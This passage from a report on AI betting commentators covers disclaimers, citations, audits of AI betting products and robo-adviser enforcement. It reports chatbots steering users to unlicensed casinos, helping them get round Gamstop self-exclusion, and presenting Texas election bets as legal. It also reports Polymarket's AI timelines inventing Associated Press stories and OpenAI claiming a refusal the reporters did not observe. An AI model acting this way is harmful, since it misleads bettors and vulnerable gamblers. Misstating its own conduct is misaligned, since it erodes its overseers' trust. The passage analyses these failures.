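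On the jar questions, the reminder made people shift their estimates less towards the advice, but it didn't make them better at telling good advice from bad. As with explanations, the difference may be that readers can check a logical argument but not an estimate from a photograph. A bettor told to verify a 60% forecast can't check it either.

Bo and colleagues also warn of alarm fatigue, in which people learn to ignore a warning they see all the time. Their participants saw the reminder on only four questions, so the experiment can't show whether people would start to ignore it after seeing it hundreds of times.

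Todkar (2026), in *The Transparency Trap*, had 52 people rate short passages of advice, some without a disclaimer and others with one in small text, in bold or in a banner at the top. The position made no significant difference to how much people said the disclaimer had influenced them. These self-reports are weak evidence, because people who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, close to the averages of 3.23 to 3.40 among people who saw one. The title's claim that disclaimers create overconfidence rests on a few written comments from people who took the warning as a sign of honesty.

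Explaining the technology may not help either. In *Human Trust in AI Search*, Li and Aral (2025) showed some participants Google's own explanation of how its AI search summaries work, including their pros and cons. On average, this had no effect on trust. However, the explanation was partly reassuring, since it included the claim that good web results reduce the risk of errors.

Whether a user sees a disclaimer can depend more on the model than on the risk. *Curbside Chatbots* (2026) collected 35,055 answers to mental-health questions from 41 models. Only 11% contained a statement that the model wasn't qualified to give medical advice. Twenty-one models included one in fewer than 2% of their answers, while Qwen 3.5 Plus did so in 91%. All the models got the same questions, so a missing disclaimer doesn't mean an answer is safer. Models recommended seeing a professional in 95% of answers to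 users who described themselves as patients or caregivers, but in 66% of answers to self-described clinicians asking about the same cases. A chatbot may similarly give fewer warnings to a bettor who writes like an expert, even if she isn't one.

### Whether citations earn the trust they get

A commentator can also cite sources for a forecast. In principle this is better than a disclaimer, because the user can check them. But citations raise trust even among people who don't check them.

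Li and Aral had 4,927 US adults read AI search answers on subjects such as inflation and gun control. Adding reference links increased people's trust in the answers and their willingness to share them. Broken or invented links had the same effect as valid ones. The participants rated their trust and risked no money, so the experiment doesn't show how much more they would have staked.

Ding, Facciani and colleagues (2025), in *Citations and Trust in LLM Generated Answers*, let 303 people ask ChatGPT any question and attached zero, one or five citations to each answer. People trusted answers with citations more, but five citations raised trust no more than one. Participants shown random citations, taken from other people's questions, trusted the answers less than those shown relevant ones. According to the paper's summary, even random citations raised trust compared with none, but the paper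 directly compares random citations with none only for answers whose citations people checked, and reports no increase there. This study is therefore weaker evidence than Li and Aral's that bad citations raise trust as much as good ones.

ChatGPT wrote each answer in that experiment before the researchers searched the web for pages that matched it, so even the relevant citations weren't the basis of the answers. A betting commentator could likewise produce a number and then find three match previews to put under it. Every link would work and be about the right match, but the list would misrepresent where the number came from.

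Good sources can improve decisions. In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (2025), 308 people answered difficult factual questions with help from an AI that was wrong half the time. When the AI gave no explanation, adding real and mostly accurate sources cut agreement with its wrong answers from 78.2% to 68.2% and raised agreement with its right ones from 67.2% to 73.4%. When it explained its answer, as chatbots usually do, the sources reduced agreement with wrong answers by less, from 82.8% to 76.9%.

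When the AI was wrong, people who saw sources gave the right answer 24.2% of the time if they opened none, and still only 37.0% of the time if they opened one. Some of this gap may reflect greater care or scepticism among the people who chose to click. Sources also raised people's confidence in their final answers, even when the AI was wrong.

The effect of such cues may fade once people know the truth. *When Should I Trust This?* (Warren, Eser and colleagues, 2026) tested confidence and source indicators on 5,151 people and found small effects on their first impressions, which disappeared when they learned whether the answer was correct. This is less reassuring for betting than for gardening or mathematics, two of the topics tested, because a bettor learns who won but not whether 60% was the right probability. A lucky win can therefore make a badly sourced forecast look sound.

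### How often people open sources

Most people don't open the sources. The rates vary with the task and with what the researchers counted.

| Study | Setting | What counted | Rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pew Research Center researchers | Ordinary Google searches with an AI summary | Clicking a cited link | about 1% of visits |
| Ding, Facciani and colleagues | Rating answers to one's own questions | Moving the mouse over a citation | 9.8% of answers |
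| Hong Kong students | Judging the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers | Clicking a reference | about 12% |
| *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* | Answering hard factual questions | Clicking a source | 25.8% of answers |

The lowest figure is the most realistic because it comes from people's normal browsing. Chapekis, Lieb and colleagues (2026), in *Investigating Click Behaviors On Google Search Result Pages*, recorded the browsing of 900 US adults in March 2025. People also clicked on ordinary search results in 8% of visits when an AI summary appeared, compared with 15% when one didn't. The study was observational, but the difference remained after the researchers controlled for the type of search and each user's habits.

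The student figure comes from Ouyang and Narechania (2026), *Analyzing the Presentation, Content, and Utilization of References*, which had only 12 participants. Click rates stayed below 25% on all nine chatbots tested, even though the task was to evaluate accuracy. In a companion study to *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, people clicked on sources 63.8% of the time, but they were thinking aloud for a researcher. A bettor with money at stake may be more careful than someone searching Google, but may also be in more of a hurry.

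Chatbot answers often give users no source to open. Biswas and Lin (2026), in *Signals, Evidence, and Context*, examined 368,644 chatbot answers that contained a claim or recommendation users could check. Of these, 31.9% invoked research, experts or another outside authority, but only 1.33% included a written-out web address. Saved conversations can lose links that users originally saw, so the true gap is probably smaller. Users questioned or disputed 28.7% of the answers, sometimes by asking the chatbot "are you sure?", which relies on the system that made the claim to check it.

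A citation can also seem to support a whole answer when it supports only part of it. Suppose a chatbot gives the user's team a 60% chance of winning and links to a report that the opposing goalkeeper is injured. The report may be accurate, but it doesn't contain the 60%. If the chatbot also links to Kalshi, where the price is 55 cents, a user who doesn't open the link may assume that the price matches the forecast. The chatbot could prevent both mistakes, even for users who don't open the links, by writing, "The goalkeeper is out, according to the club. Kalshi's price is 55 cents. The 60% is our own estimate."

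### Wording a warning for bettors

The warnings that did best in these experiments told people something specific about the choice they faced. The table applies the same approach to common notices. The figures in the first and last rows are invented, and a company would have to supply its own.

| Usual notice | More useful wording |
|---|---|
| AI can make mistakes | When we said 60% and the price was about 55 cents, 56% of 1,100 teams won |
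| Past results don't guarantee future wins | A service with no edge wins at least 7 in 10 of these bets 27% of the time |
| Trading involves risk | If the market price is right, this bet costs you about $3.50 per $100 |
| We may receive compensation | The exchange pays us $2 if you place this bet |

Stating the loss as a loss has the best support, since it improved comprehension and appears to have reduced spending. The conflict-of-interest wording has the weakest support, because people are poor at adjusting for disclosed conflicts and can't tell the size of the bias from the size of the payment. A company should test any of these sentences by measuring how much money users stake, because people's own reports of whether a warning influenced them are unreliable.

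Timing matters too, though the evidence is more about whether people notice information than about what they then bet. The Behavioural Insights Team's *Comprehension of gambling odds* (2022), a British report based on experiments, recommends showing a game's odds prominently and before any other information about it. The British standard requires only that the odds be "easily available", so in practice they are easy to miss. In a betting app, the natural place for this information is the screen where the user enters her stake, since the app can then convert $3.50 per $100 into the cost of her bet.

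The notices in the left-hand column may protect the company in a dispute, but they are equally true of every forecast, so they can't help a user tell a good bet from a bad one. A warning that appears only when something has changed is more informative, and users are less likely to tire of it. If the contract rises from 55 to 59 cents while she is reading, the app could show a warning that its forecast no longer justifies the price.

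## Audits of AI products used by bettors

Polymarket puts a small warning beside the AI-written news timelines on its betting pages. An audit by Columbia University's Tow Center for Digital Journalism, published in the Columbia Journalism Review (CJR) in August 2026, found that some of the events in those timelines never happened. Outside audits like this one can establish what a product shows its users, but seldom what the users then do.

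### Invented news on Polymarket

CJR's *Polymarket's AI is Feeding Users Fabricated Information* (2026) draws on every timeline from Polymarket markets with at least $1 million at stake, covering 152 markets and over 65,000 entries. It found 353 links to Associated Press stories that don't exist, and the news agency confirmed that none was authentic. One entry stated that Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez was running for president in 2028, which she had never said. Six weeks later, another reported that a fundraising shortfall had cut her price by 40%. The timelines also showed Josh Shapiro losing his re-election race in July 2025 and winning it that September, more than a year before the vote.

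Other links led to real pages but were labelled with the wrong source. A link labelled "Reuters" went to a local sports radio station's site, and one labelled "The Hill" went to the site of a communications firm in Washington.

Each entry also explains a real price movement, but some of the explanations were invented. If a contract suddenly falls by 10 cents, a bettor has to consider whether one large order moved it or whether other traders know something she doesn't. A false explanation hides the fact that she still doesn't know which it was.

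The 353 links come to about one for every 184 entries. This figure counts only one kind of mistake involving one news agency, so the full share of faulty entries is probably higher. The errors were concentrated in election markets, and almost a third of the markets with timelines had at least one false Associated Press link. The audit didn't measure how many people read the entries or traded on them.

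### How "edging closer" became a deal

The most instructive error concerned a market on when the US and Iran would reach an agreement. On 23 May, the Financial Times reported that the two countries were "edging closer" to one, and that President Trump put the odds at 50/50. Pravda Trump, a website in a pro-Russian influence network, misreported this as a concluded deal. There was no deal, and no news organisation had reported one. Polymarket's timeline then attributed the report of a deal to the Financial Times, with a link that carried the newspaper's name but led to Pravda Trump.

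The AI summary seems to have picked up the false certainty from Pravda Trump, so a test of whether the AI summarises its sources faithfully might have missed the problem. A simpler check would have caught it: comparing each link's address with the publisher named beside it. CJR reports that the timelines cite the same network over a thousand times, and that dozens of those links are labelled with the names of other outlets.

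Suppose a contract on the agreement cost 50 cents, in line with Trump's estimate, plus a 2-cent fee. A user who believed the timeline might put the chance at 95%, allowing for a dispute over the wording. By the Kelly formula, she would stake 0.43/0.48, or about 90% of her bankroll. If the true chance was 50%, she would lose an average of 2 cents per contract, and half the time she would lose nearly her whole bankroll. A 50-cent price on a supposedly signed deal is a good reason to doubt the news, but she could easily mistake it for a bargain.

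### Polymarket's disclaimer and terms

The warning on the page describes the timeline as an "Experimental AI-generated summary referencing Polymarket data" and says it isn't trading advice and isn't used to decide how the market resolves. Polymarket's US rulebook, which it filed with the federal regulator, says the company has "no duty or obligation to verify any information" on its trading system. Customers who accept its terms of use agree not to rely on anything they read there and to check everything independently.

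A user who followed that instruction would have discovered the invented stories, because their links are dead. But most people don't open sources, and they can't tell from the word "experimental" that a cited article may not exist. The terms are also hard to reconcile with the chief executive's description of Polymarket as "the global truth machine".

David Hoffman, a law professor at the University of Pennsylvania, told CJR that such terms may make it harder for individual users to sue. He thought the terms would do less to protect Polymarket from newspapers whose names it had misused, or from state attorneys general pursuing deceptive-practices claims. Polymarket didn't answer CJR's questions.

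### Where chatbots send bettors

General chatbots can be wrong about the law as well as the news. For *Do chatbots help Texans bet on elections?*, Prem and Kshirsagar (2026) tested the free versions of Gemini, ChatGPT, Claude, Perplexity and Grok in October 2026. They told each chatbot that they lived in Austin and wanted to bet $100 on the Texas Senate race, then asked for the current odds and where to place the bet. Betting on an election is a misdemeanour in Texas. They ran the test ten times per chatbot, with no saved history, and classified the answers by hand.

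Of the 50 answers, 48 directed the user to a prediction market, although the question hadn't named one. In 37, the chatbot presented the market as a legal place to bet, sometimes with a caveat. When the researchers asked in a separate conversation whether election betting was legal in Texas, every chatbot mentioned the ban. But fewer than half of the 50 answers mentioned it, even though the user was about to bet.

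The law on prediction markets is unsettled. The federal regulator claims sole authority over them, which would override state bans, but states such as Utah dispute this. Two federal appeals courts have taken different positions on prediction market contracts. A chatbot that calls the bet lawful is therefore overconfident, even if its odds are accurate. Prem and Kshirsagar argue that the Texas ban should normally be treated as in force until a court rules otherwise.

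The test used one question about one race. The question asked where to bet, which invited the chatbots to name a venue, so people who ask only who will win may get a different answer. The researchers recorded whether the chatbots gave odds, but didn't check whether the odds were accurate or whether the chatbots said how much to trust those odds.

*AI chatbots lure vulnerable gamblers to unlicensed betting websites* (Peigné and Portocarrero, 2026) describes a broader test by the journalism group Investigate Europe. Over two weeks, reporters questioned seven chatbots in ten European countries, using local languages. Their requests included casinos with the biggest bonuses and sites that didn't require proof of age. Three-quarters of the replies recommended unlicensed sites. In Greece, ChatGPT promoted ten casinos, all on the national regulator's blacklist.

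The reporters also asked for casinos outside self-exclusion schemes such as Britain's Gamstop, which let people block their own access to every legal gambling site in a country. When asked for the "top 10 online casinos not on Gamstop", all seven chatbots named sites that might get round the scheme. Grok wrote that fewer restrictions made the experience "more flexible and potentially more rewarding". Some replies included warnings. Across the whole test, Claude was the chatbot most likely to avoid naming unlicensed sites.

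These prompts were meant to expose failures, so the three-quarters figure doesn't apply to ordinary questions about gambling. The test also covered casinos, not forecasts. It still matters for betting commentators because the request itself gave the chatbots a strong clue to a gambling problem. Anyone asking for a casino outside Gamstop has quite possibly excluded herself from the legal ones.

### Who earns when the user bets

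Kalshi and Polymarket have announced partnerships that bring their data into Google, Perplexity and Grok, according to Prem and Kshirsagar. Polymarket also supplies probabilities to the Wall Street Journal and Barron's through a deal with their publisher, Dow Jones. An exchange that earns a fee on every trade benefits when more people see its prices, and it loses a fee whenever a commentator tells someone that neither side of a contract is worth buying.

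The Texas test suggests that chatbots will send people to exchanges without being paid to. Anthropic isn't among the partners the researchers list, yet at least eight of Claude's ten answers must have directed the user to a market, because only two of the 50 answers in the test did not. A simpler explanation than partnerships is that chatbots are answering the question they get. Partnerships could still affect which exchange a chatbot names or how prominently it shows the price.

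Sportsbooks have a more direct interest in their customers' losses. *FanDuel Says It Wiped The Floor With Users On NFL Bets* reports that FanDuel's sportsbook revenue rose 35% in the fourth quarter of 2025, while the amount customers bet rose only 3%. The company therefore kept about 31% more of each dollar bet. Some of that increase may be luck, and the article notes that customers who lose too quickly may leave. FanDuel also promotes combination bets, which have higher margins, so an assistant that helps people build them benefits the company whether or not its probabilities are accurate.

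In September 2026, the New York Times reported that DraftKings, FanDuel's main rival, had used machine learning to find customers who would respond to promotions and then lose. A former analyst, Jayden Butts, said he had tested a model that gave each customer a weekly "elasticity" score (quoted in Defector's *The Gambling Companies Need Their Customers' Misery*, 2026). Customers with below-average scores got fewer incentives. He summarised the purpose as "Is this person going to give us more than we're giving them?" *NYT: DraftKings Scored Customers by Expected Losses* (Tupikova, 2026) reports that the model dates from 2023 and ranked online casino players, not sports bettors, by how much they were expected to lose per promotion.

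Suppose a promotion costs the company $10, and the casino game keeps 10% of all money bet. A customer who responds by betting an extra $200 loses $20 on average, so the company makes a $10 profit. One who bets an extra $50 loses $5 on average, so the company loses $5. A model that picks customers by expected profit will favour heavy losers even if nobody designed it to find people with a gambling problem.

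DraftKings rejects the account. Its chief executive, Jason Robins, said the claim that it targets "people who are losing gamblers and have gaming issues" was "completely false" (Gonzalez, 2026, *DraftKings CEO Says New York Times Has Been Writing 'Slanderous' Stories*). The company's head of responsible gambling, Lori Kalani, compared the tools to other companies' marketing. In November, DraftKings told three members of Congress that it doesn't target likely losers, but it withheld its loss and revenue figures (Tupikova, 2026, *DraftKings Tells Congress It Does Not Target Losing Bettors*). The former employees' on-the-record accounts are fairly strong evidence that the model existed, but it is hard to judge how much it changed customers' losses without the figures.

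Another former employee, Jake Shannin, said his team had found that even simple rules could predict which customers would need an intervention better than guessing could. The company cancelled the team's presentation in early 2025. Kalani told the Times that the approach "wasn't evidence-based" and that the existing system was better.

An outside test gives some reason to doubt the existing system. *Federal and State Officials Ramp Up Scrutiny of DraftKings* (Pearson, 2026) reports that DraftKings made a ProPublica reporter a VIP when he deliberately bet like a problem gambler. The app kept encouraging him to bet after he had turned on tools meant to slow him down. This was one account, so it doesn't show how often the system fails. Partly in response to the two investigations, Louisiana's gambling regulator gave DraftKings a four-month permit instead of renewing its five-year licence. The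 Massachusetts regulator told its staff to survey how every licensed operator uses AI, according to *Massachusetts to Review How Sportsbooks Use AI After the DraftKings Report* (Tupikova, 2026).

None of these reports says that DraftKings changed a forecast to suit a customer's score. But a company that can predict who will lose could use that prediction to choose which bets its assistant suggests. Researchers could test for this by opening accounts with different betting histories, asking each assistant the same question about the same match, and comparing the suggestions.

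*More Americans see gambling on sports as an investment tool* (Dyos, 2025) reports that Robins has also said most bettors know they're "likely to lose money" over the long term. If he is right, an assistant that stated the expected loss on each bet would tell most customers nothing new, and sportsbooks should have little reason to object to it.

### What developers ask of their models

The companies that build the underlying models publish rules for them, several of which apply to betting. In the 2025 editions of its Model Spec, OpenAI asks its models to communicate uncertainty when it would, or should, affect what the user does. By that standard, someone about to buy a 55-cent contract needs to hear more about the basis of a 60% forecast than someone who is curious. OpenAI also asks its models to give information on financial and other regulated subjects without giving regulated advice.

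In early 2025, OpenAI's usage policies barred people and businesses from using its models to facilitate real-money gambling. A revision that October barred tailored advice that requires a licence unless a licensed professional is suitably involved. Whether such rules apply depends on how one classifies a bet. An exchange describes its contracts as financial products, while a state like Texas may treat buying one as gambling.

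Under Anthropic's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, the model should not convey more or less confidence than it has. If a legal activity endangers only the user, Claude should generally respect her choice but also care about her long-term interests. Businesses can restrict what Claude does for their customers, but can't direct it to deceive those customers in ways that harm them. A sportsbook could therefore limit a Claude-based assistant to its own markets, but couldn't have it exaggerate a combination bet's chance of winning.

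Anthropic's 2025 usage policy classed investment advice as high-risk. Businesses that used Claude to give consumers such advice had to disclose the use of AI and have a qualified professional review the advice first. If these requirements applied to betting tips, most live tips would be impractical, because the odds could change before the reviewer finished.

Only testing can show whether an AI model follows its company's published rules. After Investigate Europe's findings, OpenAI said that ChatGPT "is trained to refuse requests that facilitate illicit behaviour" and had refused in this case. But Peigné and Portocarrero describe it listing casinos outside Gamstop, with a warning that players must do their own safety checks. In Austria, Copilot recommended unlicensed casinos. Microsoft replied that Copilot has several layers of protection and encourages users to review its sources.

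### Declining, answering plainly, or adding friction

A developer has three broad options when someone asks a chatbot for odds. The chatbot can decline, answer plainly, or answer with both friction (small obstacles, such as leaving out the link to the exchange) and help for people who may have a gambling problem.

Refusing to discuss odds is simple, and it keeps the chatbot from helping with bets that may be illegal. But Kalshi's prices are public and most of its visitors don't trade, so a refusal would mainly withhold news from people who had no plan to bet. It would also withhold the advice bettors most need, which is often not to bet. After fees, for example, any forecast between 51% and 57% is a reason not to trade a 55-cent contract. A user who is refused may then ask a sportsbook's assistant, and the sportsbook earns money if the user bets.

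It's hard to say which questions an AI product should refuse to answer. People can bet on elections, court rulings and the weather, so refusing by topic would rule out much of the news. Refusing only when someone mentions a bet is narrower, but users can get round that by not mentioning the bet.

A plain answer treats the user as an adult and gives her a number to compare with the price. This is probably the right policy for someone who wants to know who is ahead in a Senate race. The Texas test shows the policy's weakness, because an answer can give accurate odds and a working link but omit that the bet may be a crime. Accurate odds are also little help to someone who can't stop betting. If the answer draws her back into gambling, the harm far outweighs even a real three-point edge.

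Friction does little harm to an ordinary user before a match, when the price is barely moving. It is harder to identify the users who need more than that. Suppose 5% of the people who ask about odds have a gambling problem, and a chatbot recognises 80% of them but wrongly flags 10% of everyone else. Among 1,000 users, it would flag 40 people with a problem and 95 without one, so about seven in ten flags would be wrong. These rates are invented, but the same thing happens whenever a problem is fairly rare and the signs are ambiguous. The chatbot should therefore respond mildly to an ambiguous sign, for example with a sentence about deposit limits, which does little harm if the guess is wrong.

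A chatbot should respond more firmly when a user shows clear signs of a gambling problem, such as asking for a casino outside Gamstop or saying she needs to win back her rent. It should decline to name a site or pick a bet, and offer support for problem gambling instead.

The best policy therefore depends on the request.

| Request | Decline | Answer plainly | Answer with friction and help |
|---|---|---|---|
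| Who is likely to win the Senate race? | Withholds public information | Best choice | Adds obstacles for no clear reason |
| Is this 55-cent contract worth buying? | Loses the chance to advise against it | Gives 60%, but she may overlook the fee | Best choice: adds the break-even price and the basis of the forecast |
| Where can I bet $100 on the race from Texas? | Safe, but leaves the law unexplained | May send her to an illegal bet | Best choice: explains the ban and the dispute before anything else, and gives no link |
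| Which casinos aren't on Gamstop? | Best choice, with an offer of help | Helps her get round her own decision | Too weak if it still names a site |

The audits counted statements from chatbots and betting sites but did not measure users' losses, so this ranking is based more on argument than on measurement. A trial could randomly assign users to the three policies and compare their stakes and losses, as Newall and colleagues did when they measured spending under different casino warnings.

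Sportsbooks may also be the wrong companies to design the friction. The ProPublica reporter had opted into tools that were supposed to slow his betting, but DraftKings' promotions worked against them. Pearson reports that Ohio regulators have responded with a proposed rule that would limit when betting apps can send advertisements to people who have turned on such tools.

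## The record of robo-advisers

Robo-advisers have managed people's savings for more than a decade. In that time, economists have measured how clients fared, and US regulators have penalised several companies. The research and the penalties are both useful for judging what a betting commentator should disclose, although a robo-adviser's client starts from a much better position than a bettor.

### From questionnaire to portfolio

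A typical robo-adviser begins with a questionnaire about the client's goals, time horizon and tolerance for losses. Software turns the answers into a risk score, matches the score to a mix of shares and bonds, and buys low-cost funds in those proportions. When price changes alter the mix, the software restores it by trading, which is called rebalancing. If a client has $6,000 in shares and $4,000 in bonds, and the shares rise by 20%, shares make up 64% of her portfolio instead of 60%. The software then sells $480 of shares and buys bonds with the proceeds.

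*The diversification and welfare effects of robo-advising* (Rossi and Utkus, 2024) describes Vanguard's Personal Advisor Service, the world's largest robo-adviser in 2019. The software assigns each client to one of five investment paths and gives her a plan that includes the probability that she will reach goals such as a secure retirement. A human adviser explains the plan. Once the client accepts it, the software trades for her, checking her holdings every quarter and rebalancing if they have drifted far enough.

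Many robo-advisers choose the mix with a method that Harry Markowitz published in 1952. It takes the expected return and volatility of each investment, and how closely their returns move together, and finds the portfolios with the highest expected return for each level of risk. If *n* shares all have volatility *σ* and each pair has correlation *ρ*, a portfolio split equally among them has a volatility of

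*σ* √(*ρ* + (1 − *ρ*)/*n*).

If each share has a volatility of 40% and the correlation between any two is 0.3, a portfolio of two shares has a volatility of 32% and a portfolio of ten has a volatility of 24%. Adding more shares can't reduce it below 22%. If the shares have equal expected returns, the investor doesn't give up any expected return by diversifying. Most of the benefit comes from the first few shares, so people who own only one or two have the most to gain.

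The method depends on estimates, and treating them as exact causes the same kind of trouble as betting a full Kelly stake on an uncertain forecast. *The Promises and Pitfalls of Robo-advising* (D'Acunto, Prabhala and Rossi, 2018) explains that designers often use "shrinkage", which pulls extreme estimates towards more moderate values. A bettor who moves a chatbot's 60% forecast towards the market's 55% does something similar.

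### How clients fared

D'Acunto and colleagues studied a tool that an Indian brokerage introduced in July 2015. It loaded a client's shares and used three years of prices to recommend how much to hold of each, and of up to 15 others that were easy to trade. The client could then make all the recommended trades with one click.

The results depended on how many stocks people owned beforehand. Those with one or two roughly doubled the number they held, their portfolios became much less volatile, and their returns improved relative to the market. Those with more than ten ended up with slightly fewer and paid more in trading fees, with no significant improvement in returns. Across all users, monthly fees rose by about 15%.

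The tool also seems to have reduced some common mistakes. Investors tend to sell shares that have gained more readily than shares that have lost, and this gap narrowed by about 30%. Some of the improvement may have been automatic, since investors who clicked the button were making the software's trades instead of their own.

People who choose to use such a tool may have been about to change their habits anyway. D'Acunto and colleagues therefore looked at days when the brokerage's staff phoned clients to promote it. They compared clients who answered and used the tool during the call with clients who didn't pick up. Most of the results held, but the fall in volatility disappeared. The comparison is still imperfect, because some clients who missed the call would have declined to use the tool if they had answered.

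Rossi and Utkus followed more than 55,000 Vanguard clients who had managed their own investments before joining the company's robo-adviser. After they joined, the share of their money in index funds, which hold a whole market instead of trying to pick winners, rose from 46% to 81%, and the share in cash fell from 19% to 2%. Their Sharpe ratio, which is the expected return above that of a safe asset, divided by volatility, rose by 16.1%. It rose because risk fell by 15.8%, while expected returns fell only slightly. The clients who gained most had held few shares, few index funds or few foreign investments.

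The effect on clients' costs is harder to judge. Average fund fees fell from 0.23% of assets a year to 0.10%, but Vanguard also charged up to 0.30% for the advice. On $400,000, close to the median portfolio, total annual fees could have risen from $920 to $1,600. Clients also saved about six hours a year, which Rossi and Utkus value at $450. They call their results descriptive because clients chose to join. Utkus worked at Vanguard until 2020, and Rossi is an unpaid consultant there.

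Vanguard's software made the trades itself, and clients spent less time managing their money. The Indian tool left each decision to the client, and its users logged in more often. A betting-app chatbot that offers a new forecast whenever someone asks is closer to the Indian tool, which increased trading most among people who gained nothing from it.

### The enforcement cases

The US Securities and Exchange Commission announced its first two cases against robo-advisers in December 2018. The companies in these cases, and in the later cases below, settled without admitting or denying the findings.

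Hedgeable, a New York company with about $81 million under management, advertised that its clients earned 4.2% a year in 2014 and 2015, while two rivals' clients lost 0.53%. The SEC's *In the Matter of Hedgeable, Inc* (2018) describes the comparison's flaws. Hedgeable had counted 22 client accounts in 2014 and 38 in 2015, and left out 1,104. It disclosed that it counted only accounts open for the full calendar year, but not that this excluded more than 96% of accounts. Clients who stayed for the whole year had probably done better than those who left, which is called survivorship bias. The rivals' figures were Hedgeable's own estimates, based on information from their websites. The 4.2% was also the two-year total, and the annual return was 2.07%.

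A tip service could mislead people in the same way without inventing any results. Suppose it recommends correctly priced 55-cent contracts, so its tips have no edge. Each contract costs customers 57 cents in full, and they quit if they are behind after ten bets. About half will stay, and on average they will have won 68% of those bets. The service could then truthfully say, "Our active customers win 68% of the time," although its tips win 55% of the time. It needs to publish results for every tip it gave, including tips to customers who left, and say how many it excluded and why.

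Hedgeable's mix-up between annual and total returns also has a betting equivalent. Someone with a $200 bankroll who places 100 bets of $10 and makes $50 has earned 5% on the money staked and 25% on the bankroll. If an advertisement says only "25% returns", customers have to guess which measure it uses.

Wealthfront was much larger, with over $11 billion under management. It offered tax-loss harvesting, which means selling investments that have lost value so that the losses reduce the client's tax bill. US tax rules disallow the loss if the investor buys substantially the same investment within 30 days, a trade known as a wash sale. According to the SEC (2018), Wealthfront told clients for more than three years that it would monitor their accounts for trades that might cause wash sales, but it didn't. Wash sales occurred in at least 31% of the accounts using the strategy. Wealthfront paid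 a $250,000 penalty, and Hedgeable paid $80,000.

A betting app makes a similar promise if it says its forecasts reflect the latest team news. The promise discourages users from checking for themselves, so breaking it can leave them worse off than if the app had made no promise. An app that can't reliably update its forecasts should show users when it last checked the team sheet.

The largest case concerned a conflict of interest at Charles Schwab, which advertised its robo-adviser as having no advisory or hidden fees but kept part of each client's portfolio in cash. Schwab moved the cash to its own bank, lent it out and kept the difference between the interest it earned and the interest it paid clients. The SEC's head of enforcement, Gurbir Grewal, said the amount of cash "was decided by how much money the company wanted to make". Schwab's internal analyses showed that, under most market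 conditions, holding the cash would earn clients less for the same risk. The SEC's *Schwab Subsidiaries Misled Robo-Adviser Clients about Absence of Hidden Fees* (2022) reports that three subsidiaries agreed to pay $187 million, including a $135 million penalty.

Such a cost can be as large as an ordinary fee. Suppose 10% of a portfolio is in cash, and the bank earns 2.5 percentage points more on that cash than it pays the client. The bank then makes 0.25% of the whole portfolio each year. This is nearly as much as Vanguard's fee for advice, but it doesn't appear as a charge on the client's statement.

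A sportsbook's free assistant can cost users money in the same way. If it persuades someone to bet $100 on a two-match combination instead of a single match, their expected loss rises from about $4.50 to $9 at the odds used earlier. The assistant would need to show both expected losses together. Experiments on conflicts of interest suggest that only disclosing the company's interest would help users less.

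Two cases in 2024 concerned false claims about AI. Delphia said that its AI used clients' data to "predict which companies and trends are about to make it big". The SEC (2024) found that Delphia didn't have the AI and machine-learning capabilities it claimed. According to LexBlog, it hadn't used any of its clients' data either. Global Predictions falsely called itself the "first regulated AI financial advisor" and advertised "expert AI-driven forecasts". Delphia paid $225,000 and Global Predictions paid $175,000.

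By the same standard, a company that repeats Kalshi's price shouldn't sell it as its own AI's forecast.

The SEC also objected to a clause in Global Predictions' contract that improperly limited the company's liability. A company that owes its customers the duties of an investment adviser can't remove those duties with a disclaimer like Polymarket's.

None of these companies paid a penalty for overconfident forecasts. The SEC could check the claims at issue against account lists, internal analyses and the companies' own software. If a commentator says 60% when the true chance is 55%, there may be no false document to find, and a regulator would need hundreds of results to detect the error. Such enforcement can make companies keep honest records, but users still have to judge from those records whether the forecasts are good enough to bet on.

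### Personal advice and publication

US investment advisers have a fiduciary duty to act in their clients' best interests and fully disclose any conflicts. The provisions the SEC used against Hedgeable require proof only of negligence, not intent to deceive. Advisers must also keep the records behind any performance figure they send to ten or more people. SEC investigators found that Hedgeable couldn't produce these records.

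The law exempts genuine newspapers and financial publications "of general and regular circulation". In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exemption to investment newsletters published by Christopher Lowe, whose registration as an adviser the SEC had revoked after several criminal convictions. The Court reasoned that Congress had meant to regulate personal advice, but Lowe's newsletters offered every subscriber the same commentary. To qualify, a publication must also contain genuine commentary rather than promotion, and appear regularly, without being timed to particular market events.

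A chatbot that answers a question about one bet has features of both a newspaper column and personal advice. It responds to one person when she asks, often just before the event, but it may give the same 60% forecast to anyone who asks. If it only adds that the contract is worth buying below 58 cents before the fee, the answer still resembles a newspaper column, because the break-even price is the same for everyone. If it uses a saved record that she has $1,000 and lost $300 last week to recommend an $18 stake, the answer looks much more like personal advice.

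A company worried about liability would be making a mistake if it gave users only a percentage, because it can provide the break-even price, the basis of the forecast and the past record without any personal information. Only advice on how much to stake, or whether to bet at all, depends on the user's circumstances.

For prediction markets, the law on futures and similar contracts is more relevant. Mondaq's *CFTC Issues Guidance and Advanced Notice of Proposed Rulemaking* explains that event contracts may count as "swaps", which would bring them under the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). This law defines an adviser more broadly. Its definition of a "commodity trading advisor", quoted in a US Department of Justice brief, covers anyone who advises others on trading for compensation or profit, "either directly or through publications, writing, or electronic media". Publishers are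 excluded only if the advice is "solely incidental" to their business. The CFTC (2006) confirmed that the term includes newsletters and websites whose advice isn't personal.

In *Taucher v. Born* (1999), publishers of futures advice challenged the requirement to register, and the U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia ruled that applying it to them violated their right to free speech. The court also noted that even a registered adviser had no legal duty to check whether futures trading suited a client. The CFTC then stopped requiring registration from advisers who don't tailor their advice to particular clients, though the rules against fraud still apply to them.

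A $77-a-month tip service for Kalshi contracts plausibly meets this definition, because its whole business is advice on trades. The argument that such advice is incidental is stronger for a general chatbot, since most of its users ask about other things. If the user places the same bet with a sportsbook, state gambling law generally applies instead. The user's protection may therefore depend on where she bets and which product she asked, even if every product gave the same 60% forecast.

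European and British law draw a similar line between personal recommendations and general information. Britain's Financial Conduct Authority (FCA) has designed a category between the two, called targeted support, in which authorised firms make suggestions to groups of people with similar needs. It covers pensions and investments, but the idea would also suit AI betting commentators, which could give all users the same warning about live bets without assessing each person's finances.

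### Regulators on AI advice

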